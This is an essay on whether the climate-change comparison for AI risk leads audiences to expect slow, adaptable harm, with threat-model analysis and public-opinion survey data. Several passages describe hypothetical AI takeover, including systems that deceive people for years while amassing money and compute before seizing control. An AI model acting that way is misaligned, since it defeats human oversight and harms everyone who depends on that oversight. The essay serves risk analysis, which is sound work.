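# The climate change comparison for AI risk and the pace of harm it suggests

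## The climate comparison and the objection to it

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the danger to climate change. The comparison is convenient because most audiences already know what climate change is, many of them worry about it, and governments have spent decades building institutions to deal with it. The similarity they have in mind varies. Some mean that experts are raising an alarm, others that countries will have to cooperate, and others that powerful companies do not want countries to cooperate.

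One objection to the comparison concerns the pace of harm, which can range from gradual damage to a single event. People who think of climate change as slow may expect slow damage from AI if they are told the two are alike. Whether they would be wrong depends on the AI outcome being considered, and writers on the subject fear at least two quite different ones.

### What people fear from AI

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule important AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, regaining control would then be extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it could be.

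A sudden takeover is a loss of human control within days to months, caused by AI systems acting against human wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual story, in which AI capabilities jump or AI systems betray people in a coordinated way, perhaps after a period of deception, and the systems outmanoeuvre both individuals and institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) finds similar accounts by many authors, from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 through Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord to Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025.

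Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the concept, argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work and participation, and that AI would remove this dependence. They think the loss of influence could be permanent.

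Researchers define loss of control in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for both outcomes, since it includes cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. Even the two definitions from the broadest consultations differed in the outcomes they covered and their expected timelines. Older safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a capable system either has or has not crossed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, treats it as a matter of degree.

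### How people use the comparison

The best-known use of the comparison is by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, he said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He added that the international community had taken too long to coordinate its response to warming, and DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him as concluding, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports his proposal that oversight could start with a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

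*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, June 2026) also calls for an intergovernmental panel on AI, which would report perhaps every six months. The article, by a company director who invests in AI firms, describes climate change and loss of control over AI as two civilisation-scale risks and says the world takes only one of them seriously.

Others want to use the comparison to explain the risk to people who have never thought about it. In a thread of short posts that Cole Wyeth opened in September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one contributor asked whether existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably permanent) could be explained by analogy to climate change, as a threat that is not yet clearly visible but that experts say will be if the world continues on its present path. The contributor acknowledged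 various disanalogies but still thought this particular comparison was honest and likely to persuade the left.

One reply rejected the comparison on the grounds that climate change is a catastrophic risk but was never an existential one, and that people who call it existential have already confused the discussion. The critic added that the subject is extremely partisan, and that listeners who care about something else will probably call AI a distraction from the real issues. The critic preferred a comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Laboratories doing that research also promise benefits to society, while outsiders have little reason to trust their containment. Another commenter expected right-wingers to oppose AI safety automatically if they heard it was like climate change. The critic mentioned pace only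 in an aside, saying that AI would arrive too soon for worries about the climate of 2100 to matter.

People also use the climate comparison to answer the claim that AI's present harms make worry about future AI unnecessary. They argue that, by the same logic, today's hurricanes and wildfires would make worry about famine in 2100 unnecessary. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a reader, Eugene Norman, who rejected this comparison. He wrote that later climate harm is an accelerated version of present climate harm, whereas nothing guarantees that today's narrow AI will lead to a superintelligence, and he thought it would not. He objected that the imagined AI danger is discontinuous, meaning that smaller steps of the same kind do not lead up to it.

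Campaigners on AI risk look to the climate movement for lessons in strategy. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about May 2023, notes that each problem produces a wide range of harms through a single channel (greenhouse gases for climate change, growing capability for AI). It recommends a "long game" of building organisations, political relationships and public support. A climate campaigner who began reading about AI safety in the summer of 2026 expected an unfamiliar field, but found the form and framing of many of its debates quite familiar.

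The campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, is mostly about the climate movement's mistakes. The movement let people see its target of 1.5°C of warming as a single point beyond which disaster would follow, though the science pointed to many separate thresholds, and it had to change its message when 2024 became the first full year above the target. For years it also treated adaptation (adjusting to the harm that comes anyway) as giving up on mitigation (reducing the cause). The campaigner suspects that people in AI safety are repeating both errors and warns that they may have less time to learn, because some of the risks from advanced AI could move "a lot faster" than the long-term effects of climate change. The campaigner also acknowledges other limits to the comparison. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI,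 and AI comes with promises, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody made about fossil fuels.

These speakers most often use the comparison to evoke experts who warn of a harm before ordinary people can see it. Many also mean that AI risk, like climate change, is a global commons problem. *Analysis of key AI analogies* (Kohler, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that examines seven comparisons, explains this second point. Cutting emissions costs the country that does it and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to let the others pay. Preventing AI arms races and criminal misuse similarly requires some global cooperation.

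Another similarity is the role of corporate interests. Kohler compares the market value of the big fossil fuel companies with that of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, sees a threat in both debates from large corporations that put commercial interests ahead of social ones. Dahlgren adds a similarity that fewer people mention, a point of no return. Climate scientists use the term "tipping points" for thresholds beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly, much as AI safety researchers use "singularity" for the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply.

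Most of these writers say outright that the comparison fails on speed. Kohler says significant climate change takes decades to centuries, while AI could have dramatic effects within a few years. Chatonsky thinks the time horizon for AI could be much shorter. Hassabis, who made the comparison in 2023 to argue against delay, expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. In July 2026, as Semafor reported, he proposed that companies show new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if the body found major risks.

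People can also use the comparison to play down the danger. Gila, a software engineer, calls AI risk "real, but not existential" and says it is like climate change for that reason.

### The objection in five claims

A speaker may know perfectly well that AI could move faster than the climate and may even say so. The objection is that the audience can come away with the slow picture all the same. Set out in full, it runs:

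1. When a speaker compares two things, listeners carry over features that the speaker did not intend.
2. Audiences picture climate harm as slow, and as something to which society can adapt.
3. So they come to expect the same of AI.
4. The gravest risk from AI is sudden.
5. People who expect slow harm worry less, or give less support to the right measures.

The contributor who proposed the comparison wanted only to convey an expert warning. The critics on LessWrong, relying on something like claim 1, assumed that listeners would also pick up the party politics of climate change and the quarrel over which cause deserves attention. The objection about pace is that listeners would pick up the pace of climate change too. Kohler argues more generally that people who rely on a single analogy risk blind spots, overconfidence and a habit of fitting reality to a pattern they already hold.

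Claim 2 is about what people believe, so the physics of the climate does not settle it. The climate might have abrupt tipping points even if the public imagines a little more heat each decade, with farmers changing crops and cities building sea walls. According to claim 3, people apply the same picture to AI and imagine a little more spam, fraud and unemployment each year, with schools, courts and employers adjusting. Someone who holds this picture may be very worried about AI, but they do not expect people to lose all ability to correct what goes wrong within a single week.

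This step from climate to AI needs separate support, because a listener could think of climate change as slow and still get a different picture of AI from elsewhere. One commenter in the LessWrong thread named Skynet from the *Terminator* films and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, neither of which is a slow or manageable threat. Claim 3 therefore depends on a framing effect, in which the way someone presents a matter changes what people believe or support. Finding out whether this effect exists requires studying audiences.

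Claim 4 moves from audiences to AI itself. The 2023 essay on climate lessons argues briefly that harm from most AI risks grows by increments, as it does with each tenth of a degree of warming. It makes an exception for the point at which AI systems escape human control, and adds that nobody knows where that point lies. A sudden leap in capability might let AI systems take over before anyone realised this was about to happen, and major climate events do not unfold so quickly. Claim 4 is that the *gravest* risk is sudden, which is compatible with most of the harm from AI being slow. It would still hold if AI caused years of incremental damage and the chance of a sudden takeover were small, provided takeover was the worst of the risks.

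Claim 5 is that expecting gradual harm may mislead people in one of two ways. They may be less concerned, or they may be just as concerned but favour the wrong remedies, such as retraining workers (adaptation) when the pressing need is for limits on building systems that nobody can control (mitigation). When harm is slow, a society can often wait to see the damage and then correct its course. A sudden and permanent loss of control would leave no chance to do so, so measures have to be in place beforehand. Only one of the two effects has to be real for the objection to hold.

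If the claims about audiences hold, the comparison gives people a certain expectation. The objection also depends on claim 4 to show that this expectation is false, and on claim 5 to show that it is harmful. Without claim 4, the comparison may have taught people something true.

Writers on gradual disempowerment dispute claim 4. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI, with no jump in capability and no coordinated grab for power, could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence and plausibly in extinction. Jedlička groups them with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how lesser harms could accumulate and wear down society's resilience until it collapses. Others outside this group also question the focus on sudden harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that loss of control is most likely to emerge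 gradually. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one respondent named the belief that it comes from rogue AI and not from the slow build-up of structural harms.

Kulveit and colleagues think an audience that expects slow harm is roughly right about the pace, but they do not think it should also expect to adapt. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

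## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

The objection describes climate harm as gradual and the most serious AI risk as sudden, but both words are vague. Someone who calls a harm gradual may mean that it takes a long time, that it grows in small steps, that people will see it coming, that they could undo it, or that they could learn to live with it. A harm can have one of these properties without the others.

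### Five properties

- Speed is the calendar time between the start of a change and the point at which most of it has happened.
- Continuity is whether smaller steps of the same kind lead up to the large one.
- Visible warning is whether people can see signs of the change while they could still prevent it, and can read those signs well enough to act.
- Reversibility is whether people could restore the earlier state afterwards, within a time that matters to them (decades, say, and not millennia).
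- Room for adaptation is whether people could keep the damage tolerable by adjusting to the change, even if they could neither stop it nor undo it.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes both strike fast, but the timing of an asteroid strike is easier to predict. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, explained why to Robert Wiblin in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Once astronomers have detected an asteroid, they can calculate when it will hit using high-school physics. Geologists who noticed large amounts of magma moving under Yellowstone couldn't calculate when it would erupt, because nobody has ever observed what happens before a supervolcano erupts. Ord imagined them guessing at a 10% chance of something really bad within a century, with very little idea whether it would come in one year or in seventy.

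Summer sea ice in the Arctic is gradual in nearly every sense. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, report that its area shrinks in proportion to the forcing (the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap), and that the loss seems neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Harder cases combine the properties in less convenient ways:

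| Case | Speed | Do smaller steps lead up to it? | Warning in time to prevent it | Reversible? | Room for adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-sheet loss | Slow on human timescales | Yes | Melting is visible, the threshold is not | No | Considerable at first, with limits |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | Very uncertain | Partly | Signs exist but are hard to read | Unlikely within a lifetime | Some, at great cost |
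| Nuclear war | Hours or days, then years of cooling | No | Tension is visible, an accidental launch is not | Not the deaths; society might recover | Little |
| Pandemic | Months | Yes | Possible with good monitoring | Not the deaths; society usually recovers | Considerable |
| AI takeover prepared unseen for years | Days to months | Not visibly | None | No | None |
| Handover of decisions to AI within five years | Years | Yes | Each step is visible, the point of no return may not be | Early on, perhaps not later | Disputed |

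### Ice sheets and ocean currents

Kopp and colleagues write that ice-sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on human timescales. Past a certain amount of warming, the planet is committed to losing a large part of an ice sheet, and the sea then rises over a very long period. The people whose emissions cause that commitment may notice nothing unusual at the time. Their descendants can build sea walls, but engineers design a wall for a certain rise, and once the sea exceeds it the city needs a different approach. Kopp and colleagues list this among the thresholds at which existing ways of managing a risk stop working. A slow, continuous harm can therefore be permanent and eventually exceed people's ability to adapt.

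The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, Europe would cool significantly and its weather patterns would change, according to *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026). The likelihood of a collapse is poorly understood. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs of a climate model, which would suggest a probability of 20%, though ten runs are very few for such an estimate. Kopp and colleagues point out that in some models the AMOC collapses in some runs but not in others, even when greenhouse gases follow exactly the same path. If the real ocean is like that, there may be no single temperature at which collapse becomes certain.

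The speed of a cause can also determine whether the effect happens at all. Scientists currently estimate that the AMOC would begin to collapse at 4°C of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.4°C to 8°C. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) argue that such a figure may not mean much, because the outcome also depends on how fast the world warms. When they raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by only 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming. When they raised it faster, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. They traced the difference to a mechanism that stabilizes the circulation but works too slowly to keep up with the present increase in greenhouse gases.

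Scientists disagree about how much warning an AMOC collapse would give. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist, writes in the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2020* that tipping points in complex systems carry generic early warning signals. Statistical studies of these signals suggest that the AMOC has been losing stability over the past few decades, but they cannot reliably estimate the probability of collapse by a particular date. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that, according to critics, ordinary climate noise can produce similar signals.

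Even the speed of a collapse is hard to state. The same assessment cites a result by Kim and colleagues that, under a changing flow of fresh water, the circulation could take up to 1,300 years to collapse after passing its threshold. Such a collapse would be extremely slow if measured from the threshold, but it might be much faster if measured from when the currents began to fail. Scientists could also detect the crossing long before the worst effects arrived, which would give people a great deal of time to prepare but might be too late for prevention.

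### Nuclear war and pandemics

Ord's discussion of nuclear weapons and climate change shows the difference between a small risk of sudden catastrophe and a continuous process with delayed effects. In his essay for the United Nations report, he notes that an accidental launch and the retaliation to it could still start a nuclear war. In most years nothing of the kind happens. Climate change is already happening, and much of the harm comes long after the emissions that cause it. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that what people do about climate change now will affect others for centuries.

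The contrast holds even for some of the worst climate possibilities Ord considered. Permafrost and the methane-rich ice on the ocean floor each contain far more carbon than humanity has emitted. Ord told Wiblin that scientists think these stores will probably not all be released, or that if they are, it will happen extremely gradually, over many centuries. He added that it was hard to rule out something worse.

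Sudden and gradual harms differ partly in what is uncertain about them. The main uncertainty with nuclear weapons is whether the catastrophe will happen, while with climate change it is how far the process will go. A government can reduce the risk of nuclear war for fifty years and have no result to point to except that no war occurred. Cutting emissions has a measurable result, though it may also take decades to matter.

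Nuclear war is only partly sudden. The fighting might last hours, but ash from burning cities could cool the planet for years and ruin harvests. The danger can also build up in public view. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. People could see that the risk had risen, but they couldn't predict when a war might start. Nuclear winter researchers suggest that civilisation might collapse, though they think the cooling would be very unlikely to cause extinction directly, so survivors might be able to rebuild.

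A pandemic is both fast and continuous. Each infection leads to others without any sudden jump, yet Covid went from its first cases in late 2019 to full force in Britain and the United States by March 2020. There was still time to correct course, and several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years. Ord thinks laboratories could give earlier warning of the next pandemic by sequencing all the genetic material in waste water or airport air. A new virus would show up as a sequence that kept multiplying, potentially before anyone had symptoms.

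Slow harm lets a society wait and then change course only if people can see the damage in time and undo it. With Covid, they could do much of both, even though the disease spread within months. They have far longer to respond to the loss of ice sheets, but they cannot put the ice back. Ord told Fitch that humanity has learned mostly by trial and error, and that existential risks do not allow this because there is no next time. His point applies to any irreversible catastrophe, whether fast or slow.

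### Two ways to lose control

Suppose that AI systems spend three years acquiring money and access to computers while appearing to do what people want, and then seize control within a week. The seizure is sudden, but it follows years of gradual preparation. Someone with a complete record of the systems' actions would see each step lead to the next, while everyone else would see ordinary service followed by a disaster. Whether this takeover counts as continuous depends on what people measure, and whether it comes with a warning depends on how well they monitor the systems. Monitoring good enough to expose the preparation might make the same takeover preventable without making it any slower.

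Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this phrase in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* to support the category of decisive risk. Kasirzadeh's definition of decisive risk also requires the event to be abrupt, which distinguishes it from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse. But an event can be decisive without being abrupt or even noticeable. For example, warming could irreversibly commit an ice sheet to melting in a year that looks much like the year before.

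A handover of decisions to AI could also have a moment like that. Companies and governments might pass one kind of decision after another to AI systems over five years, starting with customer refunds and ending with budgets and military planning. Everyone could see each step, and for a while most steps could be reversed. A company that regretted replacing its purchasing staff could hire new people, but this would become harder once few people knew the job and all its competitors had automated their purchasing.

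In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that people could lose control to AI systems even if those systems never disobey instructions, turn on people or collude with one another. People hand over control because those who do outcompete those who don't. People could observe plenty of changes along the way, but none would have to look like an attack.

### How a continuous process can come late

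An example with invented numbers shows why a visible process can still take people by surprise. Suppose AI makes 1% of the loan decisions in a country, and its share doubles every six months. The share is 2% after six months, 4% after a year and 16% after two years. It reaches 100% after about 40 months (about 6.6 doublings).

After 20 months, halfway through, the share is 10%. The other 90 percentage points come in the second half, 50 of them in the last six months. The share never jumps, and it doubles at the same rate throughout.

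An official who drew a straight line through the figures at month 20 would overestimate the remaining time tenfold. The share has risen by nine percentage points in 20 months, so at that pace the remaining ninety would take another 200 months, or nearly 17 years, but they actually take 20 months. The official would make this error even with the right data and knowing that the process is continuous.

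Real adoption often slows towards the end, when only the difficult cases remain. A model can allow for this by having the ratio of AI to human decisions double every six months, starting at 1 to 99. AI then makes 10% of the decisions after about 21 months, half after about 40 and 90% after about 59. The last part takes longer than in the simple version, but the share still goes from 10% to 90% in just over three years.

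The timing matters most if the process becomes irreversible before it is complete. Suppose that once AI makes half of the decisions, the banks can no longer take them back because they have dismissed the people who knew how to make them. In the simple version, this happens at month 34. A year earlier, AI was making about 13% of the decisions, so waiting might have seemed reasonable.

### Why "gradual" often means years in writing about AI

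Five years would be very fast for most changes in the climate system. People who write about AI often call it gradual because they are comparing it with a takeover that lasts days or months. Mowshowitz says gradual disempowerment is gradual only "compared to the standard scenario". He likens it to "slow takeoff", the term for a comparatively slow rise of AI to human-level or superhuman ability, which can take as little as a few years. He reports that the writer Benjamin Todd suggested perhaps five to ten years when summarizing the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

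A five-year handover is twenty times slower than a three-month takeover and twenty times faster than a century-long change, so it can fairly be called "gradual" or "sudden" depending on the comparison. A listener who takes "gradual" to mean what it means for climate change would expect to have far more time than they would, even if the speaker was sincere and the prediction was right.

The difference would matter because institutions do not speed up to match. In many countries, one parliament lasts about five years. Ord warns in the United Nations report that international cooperation moves much more slowly than technology. If every new risk needs its own agreement, and countries reach it only decades after the risk becomes prominent, they may always be catching up. Such a delay is harmful with climate change, but with a five-year handover, the agreement would arrive after the process had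 ended.

Estimates also differ because people are timing different events. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, through economic competition or psychological manipulation. Davidad put human extinction ten to twenty years away because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and does not rule out that the point of no return has already passed. If Davidad is right about the order of events, people could lose the ability to change course years before they see much physical harm.

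## Whether people picture climate change as slow and adaptable

Listeners can expect AI harm to follow the pace of climate change only if they have some idea of that pace. The objection assumes that they do, and that they think of climate harm as slow and as something society can adapt to. Pollsters have asked about climate change since the 1980s, but mostly about whether it is happening, what causes it and how much it worries people. The few questions about how the harm unfolds have produced conflicting answers.

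### Five pictures of the climate

The most direct evidence comes from *Americans’ Knowledge of Climate Change* (2010). That summer, Leiserowitz, Smith and Marlon showed 2,030 American adults five simple, briefly captioned pictures of how the climate system works and asked which came closest to their own understanding.

| Picture | What the caption implies about warming | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
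| Threshold | The climate recovers from a little warming, but a lot of warming is dangerous | 34% |
| Gradual | Warming leads to dangerous effects gradually | 24% |
| Random | The climate is unpredictable, and nobody knows what will happen | 21% |
| Fragile | Even a little warming has abrupt and catastrophic effects | 11% |
| Stable | Warming has little or no effect | 10% |

If claim 2 means that most people see climate harm as gradual, these figures count against it. Fewer than a quarter chose the gradual picture, and more chose the threshold picture, which the researchers considered the best answer.

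The captions make the result less clear than it looks. Donald (2014), who reproduced them for the website Carbon Brief, took the threshold answer to mean that the effects get worse as the climate warms. That is close to the gradual picture, and the threshold caption allows it, because the caption is about how much warming is dangerous and not how quickly the danger arrives. Only the fragile picture mentions abrupt effects, so many of the 58% who chose the gradual or threshold picture could have imagined slow damage. But no caption mentions adaptation, and the gradual one ends in "dangerous effects", so even the 24% who chose it may not have expected society to cope.

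Other answers in the survey suggest that many people assumed slow change without having thought much about it. Two thirds (67%) believed, wrongly, that the climate had always shifted gradually between warm and cold periods. Only 24% chose the gradual picture of how the climate works, so at least 43% believed that past change was always gradual but chose a different picture. Some of them may have thought that human emissions had changed how the climate behaves, but many probably had no settled view and answered each question separately.

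The respondents also chose among five graphs of the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere over the past 500 years. Forty-one percent chose a straight upward line, and 40% chose the correct answer, an exponential curve. Anyone who extended the straight line would expect the next fifty years to add about as much carbon dioxide as the last fifty, which is far less than the curve implies.

Respondents' median temperature forecasts were slightly above the scientific estimates, though. The researchers told them that the Earth's average surface temperature was about 58°F and asked what it would be if nobody did anything more about global warming. The median answers were 60°F for 2020 and 62°F for 2050. Respondents may still have underrated what a few degrees can do, because they overestimated how much colder the last ice age was. Their median guess was 32°F, or 26 degrees colder than the present,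 when the real difference was roughly 7 to 12 degrees.

### Far away and easy to correct

In a national survey published in 2005 as *American Risk Perceptions*, Leiserowitz found that Americans considered climate change a moderate risk that would mostly affect people in distant places and later times. When he asked what "global warming" brought to mind, the most common answer was melting ice.

In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber offered an explanation for why people could accept what scientists told them about global warming without feeling alarmed. People take precautions against things that frighten them, and personal experience frightens them more readily than statistics do. The harm from global warming was delayed and abstract, and in many parts of the world few people had yet noticed serious consequences.

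Both studies are about distance, which is different from slowness. A dam that will burst in 2090 is a distant danger but a sudden one. Leiserowitz and Weber give good reason to think that climate change did not feel urgent to most Americans twenty years ago, but a danger can fail to feel urgent for reasons unrelated to its pace.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, identified a mistake that bears more directly on whether people think it is safe to wait. Polls showed that most Americans thought climate change posed serious risks, but also that deep cuts in emissions could wait until there was more evidence of harm. To explain this contradiction, they gave graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a scenario in which atmospheric carbon dioxide rises and then levels off. The students had to sketch the emissions that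 would produce this result, along with the rate at which oceans and plants remove the gas.

The problem works like a bathtub. The water is the carbon dioxide already in the air, the tap is emissions and the drain is removal, so that

change in the level = inflow − outflow.

Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a bathtub and 5 drain out, so the tub gains 5 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 7 litres a minute cuts the inflow by almost a third, but the tub still gains 2 litres a minute. The water stops rising only when the inflow is halved to 5 litres, and it falls only if the inflow drops further. These numbers are roughly to scale, since emissions at the time of the study were about twice removals.

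Most of the students drew emissions that stayed above removals even after the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had stopped rising, which is impossible. People who make this mistake will expect the problem to respond quickly to changes in emissions. If they also expect the damage to become visible before it is severe, waiting seems prudent, because they think they can always cut emissions later.

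The students were highly educated, so schooling alone does not seem to prevent the error. But drawing two curves for a researcher is an unusual task, and a wrong sketch doesn't prove that someone has decided to wait. A 2010 survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues included an easier version of the task. In it, 62% of Americans understood that global warming would not stop immediately if people stopped burning fossil fuels. Yet 57% either thought that carbon dioxide levels would start to fall almost at once or did not know, and only 19% knew that the gas stays in the air for hundreds to thousands of years.

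The bathtub error is a mistake about reversibility, and a person could make it while expecting the climate to change very fast. It may matter more to the objection than any belief about speed. The objectors worry that people will think they can watch the damage from AI and correct course when necessary, and the bathtub studies suggest that many people think about the climate that way.

### How much people know about tipping points

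People who have heard of climate tipping points have at least encountered the idea that the climate might change abruptly or irreversibly. In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,773 people in Britain and asked which of ten tipping points they had heard of. Of the whole sample, 25.4% had heard of none, 58.3% had heard of the loss of Arctic sea ice, and 54.1% had heard of the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Only 19.6% had heard that the Atlantic overturning circulation might slow down.

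These figures probably overstate how many people picture sudden change. Someone who has seen a documentary about polar bears knows that Arctic ice is disappearing and could truthfully tick that box without having a threshold in mind. Summer sea ice is also a poor example of a threshold, since it shrinks in proportion to the extra heat, as Kopp and colleagues point out. The tipping point that the British public knew best is therefore among the most gradual on the list, and the possible collapse of an ocean current was one of the least known. After Bellamy showed respondents a map of all ten tipping points and their main effects, they were still least likely to consider the Atlantic slowdown a serious threat.

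The film *The Day After Tomorrow* depicts a very sudden collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Bellamy cites a study of 404 people who went to see it. The film left them more concerned about climate change, but they also came to think that abrupt changes were less likely and further off. The sample was small and limited to people who chose to buy a ticket, so the study is weak evidence about the public at large. Still, it suggests that people can see a vivid picture of sudden disaster without coming to believe in one.

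Ipsos' *Global Commons Survey 2024* gives a very different impression. The polling company interviewed about 1,000 people online in each of 22 countries and asked whether they agreed that humans had brought the Earth close to tipping points, beyond which the climate or the natural world "may change suddenly" or become harder to stabilise. In the United States 61% agreed and 14% disagreed. In Britain 67% agreed, and the average across the G20 countries surveyed was 69%.

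The two thirds of Britons who agreed with the Ipsos statement in 2024 probably did not all firmly expect sudden change, since a year or so earlier a quarter of Britons had not heard of a single tipping point. The statement explained the idea, gave rainforests and glaciers as examples, and then invited people to agree. It also joined two claims with an "or", so a respondent who thought only that the climate would become harder to stabilise could also agree. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific review, cites a similar result from an earlier Ipsos poll and follows it directly with a warning about significant misperceptions.

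### When Americans expect the harm to arrive

Americans no longer place climate change as far away as they did in 2005. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,068 adults for Yale and George Mason universities, found that 47% thought global warming was harming people in the United States "right now" and 46% said they had personally experienced its effects. The share who were very worried was 29%, up from 16% in the 2010 survey. If Weber was right that experience produces worry, we would expect roughly this increase as more people come to believe they have experienced global warming.

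People still see the harm from climate change as somewhat distant. While 68% expected at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, only 45% expected that much harm to themselves. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, from a March 2026 poll, has similar figures. Of the Americans it interviewed, 61% thought the effects of global warming had already begun, 10% expected them later in their lifetime, 12% after their lifetime and 14% never. Only 45% thought global warming would threaten their way of life while they were alive.

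These answers are consistent with people picturing climate change as slow. Someone can think that the harm has begun and expect it to get a little worse every year, which is the belief audiences hold according to claim 2. That belief might even strengthen as more people become convinced that climate change is already here, since those who have lived through some of the harm have also seen society carry on.

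Stronger evidence against claim 2 comes from a question about catastrophe. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally* reports that 47% of 1,126 adult citizens surveyed in December 2025 expected to see catastrophic effects within their lifetime, while 46% did not. A quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction. For those people, a comparison with climate change would hardly suggest that AI is a manageable nuisance. Yet only 16% expected a large amount of harm to themselves over the next fifty years, so many Americans seem able to imagine a catastrophe that does not greatly harm them.

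There is less evidence on how people view adaptation. The survey by Yale and George Mason has no question on whether people will be able to adjust to a warmer climate. On the closest question, 48% agreed that new technologies can solve global warming without big changes in how individuals live. But a technology that solves the problem would be mitigation, so this question measures general optimism more than faith in adaptation.

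Other pollsters have asked how well the world will cope. YouGov found that 17% of Americans thought present efforts would be enough to avoid the worst effects, and another 9% thought no efforts were necessary. A further 40% thought people could still avoid the worst effects, but only with drastic changes. In a Pew survey covered by Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), only a quarter of respondents thought the world was equipped to address climate change. Among Bellamy's British respondents, 28.8% expected humanity's response to climate change to be at least fairly effective, and 20.0% expected this of its response to tipping points.

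People support adaptation when pollsters ask about it as a policy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, in *Despite Trump Withdrawal Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement*, reports that 80% of Americans favoured investing in infrastructure that can withstand climate change. But people can favour such infrastructure and still doubt that it will work.

### How much of an audience the claim describes

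Wording explains part of the disagreement between these surveys. The question about technology shows how large the effect can be, because two pollsters asked it in nearly the same words. Ipsos, which asked about environmental problems in general, let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. In the United States, 38% agreed, 25% disagreed and 29% took the middle option. The Yale and George Mason researchers reported only agreement and disagreement, at 48% and 52%. The two years between the surveys may account for some of the difference, but it looks as though many Americans have no real opinion on the matter and will give one if a pollster insists.

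The same is probably true of pace. Most people agree when pollsters describe sudden change, and most also agree when pollsters describe gradual change in the past. Asking people to choose between pictures is a better test because they cannot agree with everything, but the 2010 version depended on captions that did not specify how fast the change in the threshold picture would happen. None of these questions reproduces a passing mention of climate change, when the listener has no captions and relies on whatever comes to mind. Leiserowitz's finding about melting ice may therefore be as informative as the percentages.

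The most useful recent survey question for claim 2 is Australian, because it connects slowness with the idea that society can take its time. Since 2006 the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has asked people to choose among three views of global warming. The first is that the effects "will be gradual, so we can deal with the problem gradually" with low-cost measures. The second is that the problem is serious and pressing and justifies significant costs. The third is that nobody should bear any costs until the problem is certain. According to the Lowy Institute's *Climate change* (2026), 35% of Australians now choose the gradual view and 49% the serious and pressing one. Support for the gradual view rose from 24% in 2006 to a peak of 45% in 2012, then fell to a low of 28% in 2019.

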